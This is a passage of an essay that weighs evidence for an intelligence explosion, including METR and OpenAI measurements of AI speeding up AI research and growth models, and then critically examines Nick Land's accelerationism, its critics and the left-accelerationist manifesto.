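| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |

For decades the forecast looked too cautious. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby correctly reported in a *Science* note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", that the population was still above the forecast. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and had dropped below the formula's rate by the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the total population fell below the forecast. The growth rate was therefore a better guide to whether the runaway growth was continuing.

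The web article *End of the world in 2026?* says the model failed because it did not account for finite resources. That explanation is probably wrong, because food did not run out.

 

Birth rates fell instead, and they fell furthest in the richest countries. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that technology would keep everyone fed. They thought society would need a control mechanism, such as heavy taxes on large families, to lower the average to about two children, but most countries reached that level without one.

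More people used to produce more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people, but this loop broke when more food stopped leading to more people. In a 2019 essay, shortened as *1960* in Slate Star Codex Abridged, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that AI could repair the loop, because a rich society can spend money on AIs that do research even if more money no longer leads to more children. If so, showing that progress is running away requires evidence that better AI is producing more AI research and that the pace keeps rising as a result, as well as evidence that AI is improving quickly.

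### Growth over the long run

The economist Robin Hanson sees history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) and later essays, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by roughly 250, and the shift to industry by roughly 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about three weeks to three months.

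Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the figures for prehistory are mostly guesswork. But if Hanson is right, growth within each mode is steady, so ordinary economic statistics would give little warning of the next mode.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to twelve thousand years of world output, and his median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. Recent growth has been slower than such a curve requires. The world economy grew by around 5% a year in the 1960s and by around 3% in 2024 and 2025. American output per hour rose by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5% in the fifteen years before the pandemic, then picked up to between 2% and 3% in 2024. This only returns productivity growth to roughly its rate when von Foerster made his forecast.

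These figures show neither faster growth than in the past nor growth driven by AI. They are strong evidence against the idea that a singularity has already transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence against runaway progress inside AI companies, because that progress would affect factories and hospitals only after they adopted its results.

Kurzweil's chart of milestones can't outweigh these figures because, as Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), its trend ends at the present whenever somebody draws it. This happens because Kurzweil measured each event by its distance from the present. Von Foerster instead estimated the end date from his data, so his prediction could turn out to be wrong.

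### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans need. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The AI often finishes the same task several times faster than a human.

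In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons grew a little over threefold a year at the old rate, and grow about tenfold a year at the new one.

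So growth is faster than it was. It is less clear whether it is still getting faster, because a single good invention would also produce one change of rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. The method does not show why models improve, so it cannot show whether AI is responsible. An infinite time horizon would not settle the matter either. Once a model does at least as well as people on tasks of every length, its success curve never crosses 50% and the horizon is infinite by definition, even though the model might be only slightly better than a professional.

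The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. People and models get clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR warns that an expert who already knows a project would often need less time than the people it tests. Models do worse on less clearly defined tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth investigating is a large part of research, so this weakness matters more to an intelligence explosion than the share of tasks it affects would suggest.

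The technologist Ramez Naam thinks there is an enormous gap between how AI models perform on tests and how they perform at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation implied that the best models in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about twelve minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratio was still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

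If real work were always 33 times harder than the tests, both horizons would still double at the same pace, so the gap alone does not refute a claim about growth. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is stronger evidence against the claim. But four months is a short time, and researchers tend to give their tools harder work as the tools improve, which would hide some of the progress.

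### AI at work inside OpenAI

Only the companies themselves can see how much of their research AI is doing. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, as quoted by Li and colleagues, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher by mid-August.

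OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), a follow-up published in November, had better data because it measured whether the agents succeeded. It estimated that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

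This is good evidence that AI now contributes to AI research, the link whose counterpart failed for population, but it doesn't show that research as a whole is going faster. An agent can run for three days and achieve what a person would have done in an hour, or run experiments nobody needed. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

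### The doubled pace at Anthropic

Only one outside study has tried to measure both things at once. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

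Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

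If METR is right, this is faster growth and AI is contributing to it, but readers can check only that growth is faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The reasons for the 80% figure are among the missing parts.

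Anthropic may instead have got a one-time benefit from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length, a year after OpenAI did. This rival explanation fits much of the public evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the same kind of index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025, and have risen in a roughly straight line since. Nobody attributed the 2024 jump to AI systems doing research, because agents were then too weak to help much.

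Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation, since including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with the width of METR's interval, so it doesn't settle the point. A better reason to doubt nostalgebraist's explanation is that METR's staff saw the redacted data, knew that other causes were at work in late 2025, and still attributed most of the present pace to AI. Their judgment is informed, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

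### What a doubled pace would take

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress. She argues that capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing stays on trend, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that it is roughly tenfold today, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's employees report informally.

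The agreement is weak evidence because her figure depends on assumptions about how labor and computing combine, which nobody has measured well, and because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but the error was in the programmers' judgment, so better tools may not have corrected it.

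But if she is right, a tenfold gain in labor has produced a twofold gain in progress, as we would expect with heavy bottlenecks. That is still a doubling, though it is the beginning of an explosion only if the pace keeps rising. If the pace stays at the new level, progress is exponential at a faster rate. We can't tell which is happening from a single ratio between two periods.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the pace to keep rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from METR's twofold speed-up and its 80% figure. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. The group now expects AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, unless somebody deliberately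 slows development. They were right to change their minds, but the METR report was the biggest reason for the change, so their forecast gives little independent support to that report. The predicted date moved later when they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which shows how much the forecast depends on a trend through very few points.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The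 announcement is therefore a forecast, and it doesn't show that growth is already faster or fed by AI.

Cotra reads METR's data as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR was more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The drop in pretraining loss

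The steepest curve comes from OpenAI. Companies train a model to predict text before they train it to be useful, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

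That looks like faster growth, but it doesn't show the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation worth taking seriously. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, growth appeared to speed up because delayed progress arrived all at once.

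A rough calculation suggests that the backlog could be big enough to explain the faster fall in loss. The loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before the break. If it stood still for two of those years, the whole fall came in a little over one year, at a rate of nearly 0.06 a year. At that rate, the two missed years would have lowered the loss by about 0.11. This is close to the fall from February to November, which was about 0.12 at 0.156 a year. A complete standstill is the assumption most favorable to gw, and OpenAI's models may well have improved somewhat throughout. Even so, anyone who sees an intelligence explosion in this curve has to explain why catching up would not produce the same curve.

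Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's similar index breaks from its trend the way the loss does. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Much of the recent progress in AI came from that stage.

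The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection to all such curves. It argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so rescaling the vertical axis can turn a straight line into an explosion and back. The objection is sound for loss and for the Epoch index, where "twice as fast" has a precise meaning only on the chosen scale. It is weaker against measures with a natural unit, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The equations for a runaway describe that quantity, and companies would do more to settle the question by publishing it than by publishing another index.

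### The announcements

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote on his social network X that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to a company founder who had been amazed by how much programming he had done with AI over the Christmas holiday.

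Altman's essay is the more careful of the two, and it uses the word in several ways. For Vinge, an event horizon was the limit of what people can foresee. Altman seems to have meant a point of no return, since he went on to make many predictions, including systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real work in 2027. But nothing he described was irreversible in June 2025, when people could still have stopped training larger models if they had agreed to.

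His claim is better supported if "singularity" means accelerating change. He wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine, which is close to Kurzweil's view. Measurements from 2026 show that progress has been fast and has recently sped up in AI, though not in the economy. But exponential growth has no point where it suddenly takes off, so a singularity that consists of steady exponential growth has no starting date, and if it has begun now, it had also begun in 1990. Musk's evidence was that one programmer got a lot done over a holiday, which fits this sense of "singularity" at most.

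Only the third sense, Good's, would justify the excitement. Altman called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and by the end of 2026 that was a fair description. Smarter machines do help to make smarter machines, which is the weaker claim that Good's school has always made. No published measurement yet shows the self-sustaining chain reaction of its stronger claim, and OpenAI says that people there still choose what the machines work on.

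## Why did Nick Land see capitalism itself as the runaway process?

METR and OpenAI have tried to measure a feedback loop in AI research that is a few years old at most. Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, thought a much larger loop had been running since about 1500. He saw capitalism itself as the runaway process, and machines that improve machines as only its latest stage.

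Land presented this idea in the spring of 1994 at Virtual Futures, a conference at Warwick. According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), most of his audience was worn out from a rave the night before. The published text, *Meltdown*, opens with the claim that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Technocapital is his word for technology and capitalism as one self-reinforcing system. He dates its beginning to the Renaissance, when ocean trade and more methodical ways of thinking combined with growing markets.

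Land listed the years in which this process crosses a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. He didn't explain them, but each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the dates converge on 2012. The pattern is Solomonoff's speed explosion applied to world history. Land wrote that the dates follow a "logistic curve", which is odd because a logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens out.

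No singularity came in 2012. It may be unfair to hold Land to that date, since the same text includes the line "Neo-China arrives from the future" and much of it is closer to science fiction than to philosophy. The versions of the argument worth testing are those he wrote in 2014 and 2017, which are more sober and give no date.

### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

Land started from what Deleuze and Guattari had written about money and custom. According to *Anti-Oedipus*, custom in older societies fixes what each kind of thing is for and what people may exchange for it. Everyday goods, prestige goods and marriages circulate separately. Deleuze and Guattari cite studies of the Tiv, a West African people, among whom the arrival of money was enough to upset these separate circuits, because people could now measure anything against anything else. They call this kind of loosening deterritorialization.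 It happens to people too, for example when peasants leave their land and become workers whom anyone can hire for anything.

They thought capitalism could not survive only by loosening social bonds. If it dissolved every bond, it would reach a limit they called schizophrenia, meaning a complete loosening of social forms, not the illness. Capitalism works, they wrote, only by pushing this limit back. It therefore keeps rebuilding what it dissolves, a process they called reterritorialization. The state does much of the rebuilding by managing money and wages, buying weapons and policing the result. It can always add another rule to deal with trouble. After the Russian Revolution, for instance, capitalist countries made room for trade unions and the working class.

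In their phrase "accelerate the process," the process is the loosening, which they thought capitalism both speeds up and restrains. They suggested taking it further than capitalism would ever allow.

Land saw capitalism as a process that accelerates unless something outside it slows it down. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he wrote that creative destruction is the whole of capitalism, apart from "its retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". On this view, a government or union that slows the market is restraining capitalism from outside. Writing in e-flux, Alex Williams quotes Land as saying that "Capitalism has no external limit". Deleuze and Guattari wrote nearly the same sentence, but they added an internal limit that Land's version omits. For them, that limit is capital itself, which capitalism keeps moving but never gets rid of.

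McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, describes Land's project as Deleuze and Guattari "without vitalism". Deleuze and Guattari had treated desire as a productive force that might free people once it broke loose. In Land's version, the same force has nothing to do with human flourishing, and it is the machinery that breaks loose.

### Cybernetics and the Warwick group

The other half of Land's theory comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep the temperature near one value, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead of correcting it. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again and again until it becomes a howl. Land matched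 these two kinds of feedback to the two halves of Deleuze and Guattari's account, so that negative feedback keeps social forms in place and positive feedback deterritorializes them.

Engineers usually regard positive feedback as a fault that ends when something breaks or reaches its maximum. Land objected to this view in *Circuitries* (1992), reprinted in Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian's anthology *#Accelerate* (2014). He distinguished short runaways, which burn out, from long ones, in which the system redesigns itself as it grows and so doesn't use itself up. Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection in much the same way. A long runaway is a real possibility, but Land gave no way to tell it from a short one while it is still going on.

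In the same essay, Land attacked a remark in *Anti-Oedipus* that the rules of capitalism are "not even an automatic or cybernetic machine". Deleuze and Guattari meant that capitalism needs officials and managers to make decisions, and that technical machines could not replace them. Land called this "almost Hegelian in its preposterous humanism". Most later arguments about his work go back to this disagreement about whether an economy could ever run without people deciding anything.

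In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, a Warwick colleague who wrote about women and computing, set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Its members mixed philosophy with cyberpunk novels, the *Terminator* films, jungle music and the occult, and they published mostly in their own magazines. Warwick disowned the group after a few years, and it faded in the early 2000s, after Land had a breakdown. Several people around it, including the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9, became well known. The group's output is very uneven as philosophy. It deliberately blurred theory and fiction, so it is often unclear whether a sentence is a claim about the world.

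### The argument in five steps

Taken together, the three main texts contain an argument that someone could accept without any of the style:

1. Trade and industry speed each other up. A wider market makes it worth building better machines, and better machines make cheaper goods, which widen the market. Land describes the two as exciting each other "in a runaway process". In his 2014 essay, *Teleoplexy*, he builds on the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as the result of people consuming less now in order to make tools that will let them produce more later. Saving and improving technology then belong to one activity, so Land treats technology and the economy as a single process.

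2. Competition keeps whatever speeds the loop up. Firms that reinvest and become more productive outgrow firms that don't, whatever their owners intended. People first built machines in order to get things they wanted, but over time they make whatever pays for more machines. "Teleoplexy" is Land's own word for a purpose that has twisted round on itself in this way.

3. The loop processes information, so it is already a kind of artificial intelligence. Prices combine what millions of buyers and sellers know, and they guide investment although nobody sees the whole. Share prices also contain forecasts, so a machine that doesn't exist yet can attract the money that will build it. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, gives Land's short version: "capitalism is AI".

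4. People are temporary parts of the loop. A firm counts wages as a cost, so it has a standing reason to buy a machine wherever the machine is cheaper. Land wrote in 2017 that mankind is the "temporary host, not its master". In *Meltdown* he had called man "a problem, drag".

5. Once machines can also invent and invest, the loop no longer needs people. Investors' money, or by then the machines' money, flows into automation and self-improvement and ends in what Land, using Good's term, calls an "intelligence explosion". He names the whole event Techonomic Singularity.

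Much of this argument rests on familiar ideas. Economic historians would accept that markets and industry helped each other grow, and factory managers would recognize the pressure to replace wages with machines. The idea that prices carry information is standard economics, and Land says it has "long been understood". Calling the price system intelligent is a bigger step. Markets are good at revealing what people will pay for copper, but that doesn't make them good at designing a better market, and only the second ability would create the self-improving loop Good described.

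The weakest step in Land's argument is from a feedback loop to an explosion. In *Teleoplexy*, Land says that processes driven by feedback are "only explosions and traps", but the growth equation used earlier allows a third kind. When e is −0.5, technology always adds to its own speed of growth, yet the percentage growth rate keeps falling, so the process feeds itself forever without exploding or getting stuck. Whether a loop runs away depends on how large the returns are, and Land never estimates them.

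The economic record also counts against Land more than against Good because of the loop Land chose. An explosion inside a few AI companies could begin before it showed up in national statistics. But if the loop is the whole economy and has been running for five hundred years, growth should be speeding up, and the world economy grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025 than in the 1960s. Land says in *Teleoplexy* that statisticians are likely to miss a good deal, for instance when households buy computers that are really productive equipment. This is a fair point, but the effect is probably small. For growth just to have held steady since the 1960s, statisticians would now have to be missing about two percentage points a year that they did not miss then.

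### How this differs from Good's loop

Good and Land describe the same feedback, but Good's loop runs only through the design of machines and starts with a single machine that people build. Land's loop has no first machine. Nobody designed it or decided to start it, and most of the people who keep it going are only trying to earn a living.

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but in Land's picture the runaway process isn't a single machine, so making one machine docile wouldn't control it. Even if a company built a perfectly obedient system, competition would push its owners to hand over more and more decisions to it, because rivals who did so would otherwise outgrow them.

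A loop made only of software might stall for lack of chips. In an economy-wide loop like Land's, a chip shortage raises prices, and the higher prices pay for new factories. Land's loop would therefore be harder to stop than Good's, but also much slower, because it can relieve shortages only as fast as people can build factories and power stations.

Land elsewhere treats the outcome of the runaway process as inevitable, but in *Teleoplexy* he concedes that it might be stopped. He expects the process to work through large companies, research institutions and states, especially their intelligence agencies, and expects them to change its course. On some of these paths, he says, the singularity might be "aborted", perhaps in the name of "friendly AI".

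### Prediction and applause

Land both predicts the process and endorses it, though his theory leaves little room for endorsing anything. He says that which future people want is the central question of "humanist futurology", and he regards the question as a symptom of people's wish to keep things as they are. In *Circuitries* he wrote that "we no longer judge at all", but in the next sentence he judged humanity by comparing it to "a loathsome dream". In 2017 he wrote that the point of analyzing capitalism is "to do more of it".

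Land thinks human wishes make no difference, so he has no obvious reason to recommend anything to humans. Two of his other views could give him one. He holds that some ideas, which he calls hyperstitions, help to make themselves true, so promoting the process could be part of it. He also values intelligence for its own sake, whoever or whatever has it. Neither view is part of the five steps, and a reader can accept the steps and still be appalled by the process they describe.

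Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, criticises this attitude. The philosopher Vincent Le, in *The no-human future* (2026), quotes Noys's summary of it as the wish "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Noys was writing about French thinkers of the 1970s when he said this in 2010, and he made the link to Land explicit in *Malign Velocities* (2014). This is a serious criticism of anyone who hopes that suffering under capitalism will lead to something better, because worsening conditions very often just keep getting worse. Land's best reply is that he has no such hope. He promises people no reward for their suffering, so nobody can accuse him of sacrificing them for a false promise. This reply avoids the inconsistency, but it also leaves most of his readers with no reason to take his side.

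Noys also found it ironic that a cult of personality grew up around a man who wanted to dissolve the ego, a remark d'Ancona quotes with approval. It is a good joke about Land's admirers and has some force against the Warwick group's claim to be doing away with the self, but whether Land was right about markets doesn't depend on whether anyone had heard of him.

### Democracy as a brake

According to Le, Land favored a revolutionary uprising against capitalism in about 1988, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism was more destructive than such an uprising. Le argues that Land's motive throughout was to attack the human habit of treating ourselves as the center of reality, and that he kept looking for the most powerful way to do it. After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai. He later became a leading writer of neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, whose other main figure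 is the American programmer Curtis Yarvin.

His theory of feedback explains much of this turn. If capitalism accelerates by nature, something must be holding it back when progress is slow, and in a modern democracy that means elections, welfare, regulation and the people who defend them. Land and Yarvin call the universities, media, charities and civil service together "the Cathedral". Land accused them of obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", in words quoted by d'Ancona. He thinks voters care about the near future and will always choose to spend what could have been invested. He would prefer an authoritarian capitalist state, whose rulers could plan further ahead.

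*Meltdown* (1994) shows early signs of Land's later politics. It describes both social democracy and fascism as "allergic" reactions to a market that had escaped control, and it praises China's special economic zones. But it also praises "anti-authoritarianism" and calls all political institutions targets. Twenty years later, Land was recommending a stronger kind of political institution, provided it did not answer to voters.

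If the process can't be stopped, it is fair to ask why anyone needs to remove democratic limits on it. Land can answer that democracy only delays the singularity and that he would like it sooner. His own history of the world raises a better objection. *Meltdown* lists the powers that global commerce has "trashed": the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's Continental System, the Second and Third Reich and the Soviet International. None of them was a democracy, and the powers that beat Hitler and outlasted the Soviet Union included the most commercial democracies in the world. A ruler strong enough to ignore voters is also strong enough to ban a technology he finds threatening. Land would have to show that competition between such states would punish a ruler who did this, and his own examples suggest otherwise.

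The aim of removing restraints on capitalism doesn't fully explain Land's later politics. D'Ancona describes Land's belief in "race realism", the claim that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, and his alarm about immigration, but the argument about technocapital requires neither.

### Can capitalism do without the brake?

Mark Fisher admired Land and called him "our Nietzsche", but thought he had made a fatal mistake about capitalism. In *Terminator vs Avatar*, a 2012 talk in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, Fisher argued that Land had confused capitalism with the complete loosening that Deleuze and Guattari called schizophrenia. Fisher said that capitalism has to contain what it sets loose, so it can't eventually discard its "human face". Land had expected something inhuman to emerge, but since the 1990s people had instead got sentimental advertising, recycled pop culture and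 an economy dominated by near-monopolies such as Microsoft and Walmart. Fisher thought that much of capitalism's growth was illusory, and that its show of novelty hid "inertia and stasis".

Land had already answered this twenty years earlier, in his 1992 book on Georges Bataille. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes his claim that there has never been capitalism "as an achieved system", because politics has always restrained competition. On this view, stagnation is evidence of how strong the restraints are, not evidence about capitalism itself.

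The reply is consistent, but it makes capitalism into something nobody has ever observed on its own. In 2017 Land went further and said that anything able to keep feeding acceleration is capital "by essence". By that definition capitalism can't stagnate, because whatever stagnates isn't capitalism. "Capitalism accelerates" is then no longer a discovery about the economies people live in, and someone still has to find out how much of a real economy is capital in this special sense and whether that part could survive alone.

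There is reason to doubt that capitalism could accelerate without the state. Deleuze and Guattari noticed that the most advanced science is often done within the state and the army, and that military spending keeps factories busy when private demand would not. Governments also enforce contracts and rescue banks. Land partly admits this in *Meltdown*, where deregulation and the state "arms-race each other into cyberspace". If the state helps drive capitalism as well as restrain it, removing the state might slow the process.

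Fisher's examples have aged less well than his argument. It is harder to complain of stasis now that AI agents do a growing share of the work in AI companies. But he may have been right about capitalism's human face, in a way he didn't expect, because the companies that sell these systems give them a friendly manner. D'Ancona reports that Land expects people in distress to turn to a machine that will say "I understand, and I can help you". Land sees this kindness as how the machines get into people's lives. Fisher could answer that they will have to stay kind for as long as people are the customers. The two disagree about whether an economy could eventually do without human customers, with machine-run firms buying from each other. Nobody has seen such an economy, and neither man gives a good argument about whether it is possible.

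Deleuze and Guattari also gave a reason to doubt that competition always speeds up the loop. They wrote that a firm adopts an invention only when it expects the invention to raise profits. Until then it keeps its old equipment, so new methods come into use later than they could have. They noted that even during the Industrial Revolution, despite all the inventions, a great deal of obsolete machinery stayed in use. If they are right, competition favors the most profitable firms, which are only sometimes the fastest to adopt new methods.

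The obvious reply is that holding back works only if every firm does it. A firm that withholds a better method risks losing business to a rival that uses it, and high monopoly profits attract rivals. This reply is convincing where new firms can enter easily, but much weaker where patents, secrecy or the cost of a factory keep them out. A firm can also advance quickly while slowing its competitors, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping them. Land's second step therefore holds in some industries and fails in others, and the loop is considerably less efficient than he suggests.

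### Does history have a goal?

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, writing in Compact, objects that Land gives history a destination. He calls accelerationism "far too optimistic", even though it ends with humanity's extinction, because even a horrifying end gives meaning to everything that led up to it. A religious person might see history as leading to a last judgment in much the same way. Žižek prefers Freud's idea of the death drive, which he reads as a process that keeps missing its end.

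Land's best answer is in *Teleoplexy*, where he says the purpose he describes is "indistinguishable from natural-scientific 'teleonomy'", the biologists' word for things that look designed but came about through selection. A heart is for pumping blood although nobody planned it. In the same way, an economy could appear to aim at machine intelligence simply because firms that automated kept outcompeting the rest. Fisher, who was no friendlier to Land's conclusions than Žižek was, also read him as describing a process that has no final fulfillment and stops only if its material basis burns out.

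Other passages are harder to defend. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land wrote that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of its enemy's resources. If he meant this literally, the future causes the past, history does have a goal, and Žižek is right. A sensible reading is that Land was describing investors who pay today for the expected profits of machines that don't exist yet, and so bring the machines about. But those investors are responding to a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong, as many railway investors found when they lost their money in the 1840s.

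Selection can explain why things have gone in a certain direction without guaranteeing where they will end up. Eyes evolved many times, but an intelligence able to build computers evolved only once that we know of, and most lineages died out. So if Land gives up the idea that the process has a goal, he can keep his mechanism but can no longer claim that the outcome is inevitable. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian journal article on his concept of capital, sets the climate crisis against his singularity. An economy that grows only in order to grow could damage the conditions it depends on before its machines could manage without them, and it would then have been one of Land's short runaways.

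## What did left-wing accelerationists make of the idea?

Land thought capitalism would drive technology to a singularity unless politics interfered. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two left-wing political theorists, thought capitalism itself was holding technology back. In May 2013 they published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking, and left accelerationism as a political project largely dates from it.

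Their argument draws on Marx, who wrote in 1859 that an economic system first helps a society's productive powers to grow and later holds them back. Srnicek and Williams thought capitalism had reached the later stage. Companies were fighting over patents and trying to monopolize ideas, and better machines had not given people shorter hours or less stress. Instead of space travel, people were getting "marginally better consumer gadgetry". Srnicek and Williams wanted to take over and "repurpose" the networks of production, finance and logistics that capitalism had built, rather than smash them. On this view, a distribution system like Walmart's could deliver goods according to a public plan.

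Left-wing accelerationists were nearly as critical of their own side. They complained that much of the left had retreated into "folk politics", meaning local projects, street protest and endless open meetings, which could not affect a global financial system. They wanted the left to learn economic modeling and to build its own version of the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market thinkers whose ideas later shaped the policies of Thatcher and Reagan. They hoped that new ideas, media reform and stronger class organization would reinforce one another in a "positive feedback loop", the mechanism Land favored, though in their version people would drive every step.

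In complaining about gadgets, Srnicek and Williams misjudged what was developing in 2013. In autumn 2012, a few months before the manifesto, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Years of small improvements to a consumer gadget had produced the hardware that started the present boom in AI. Srnicek and Williams had a better case that companies overlook useful ideas, since Canadian public money had helped keep research on neural networks going when few companies were interested.

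### Speed, direction and the singularity

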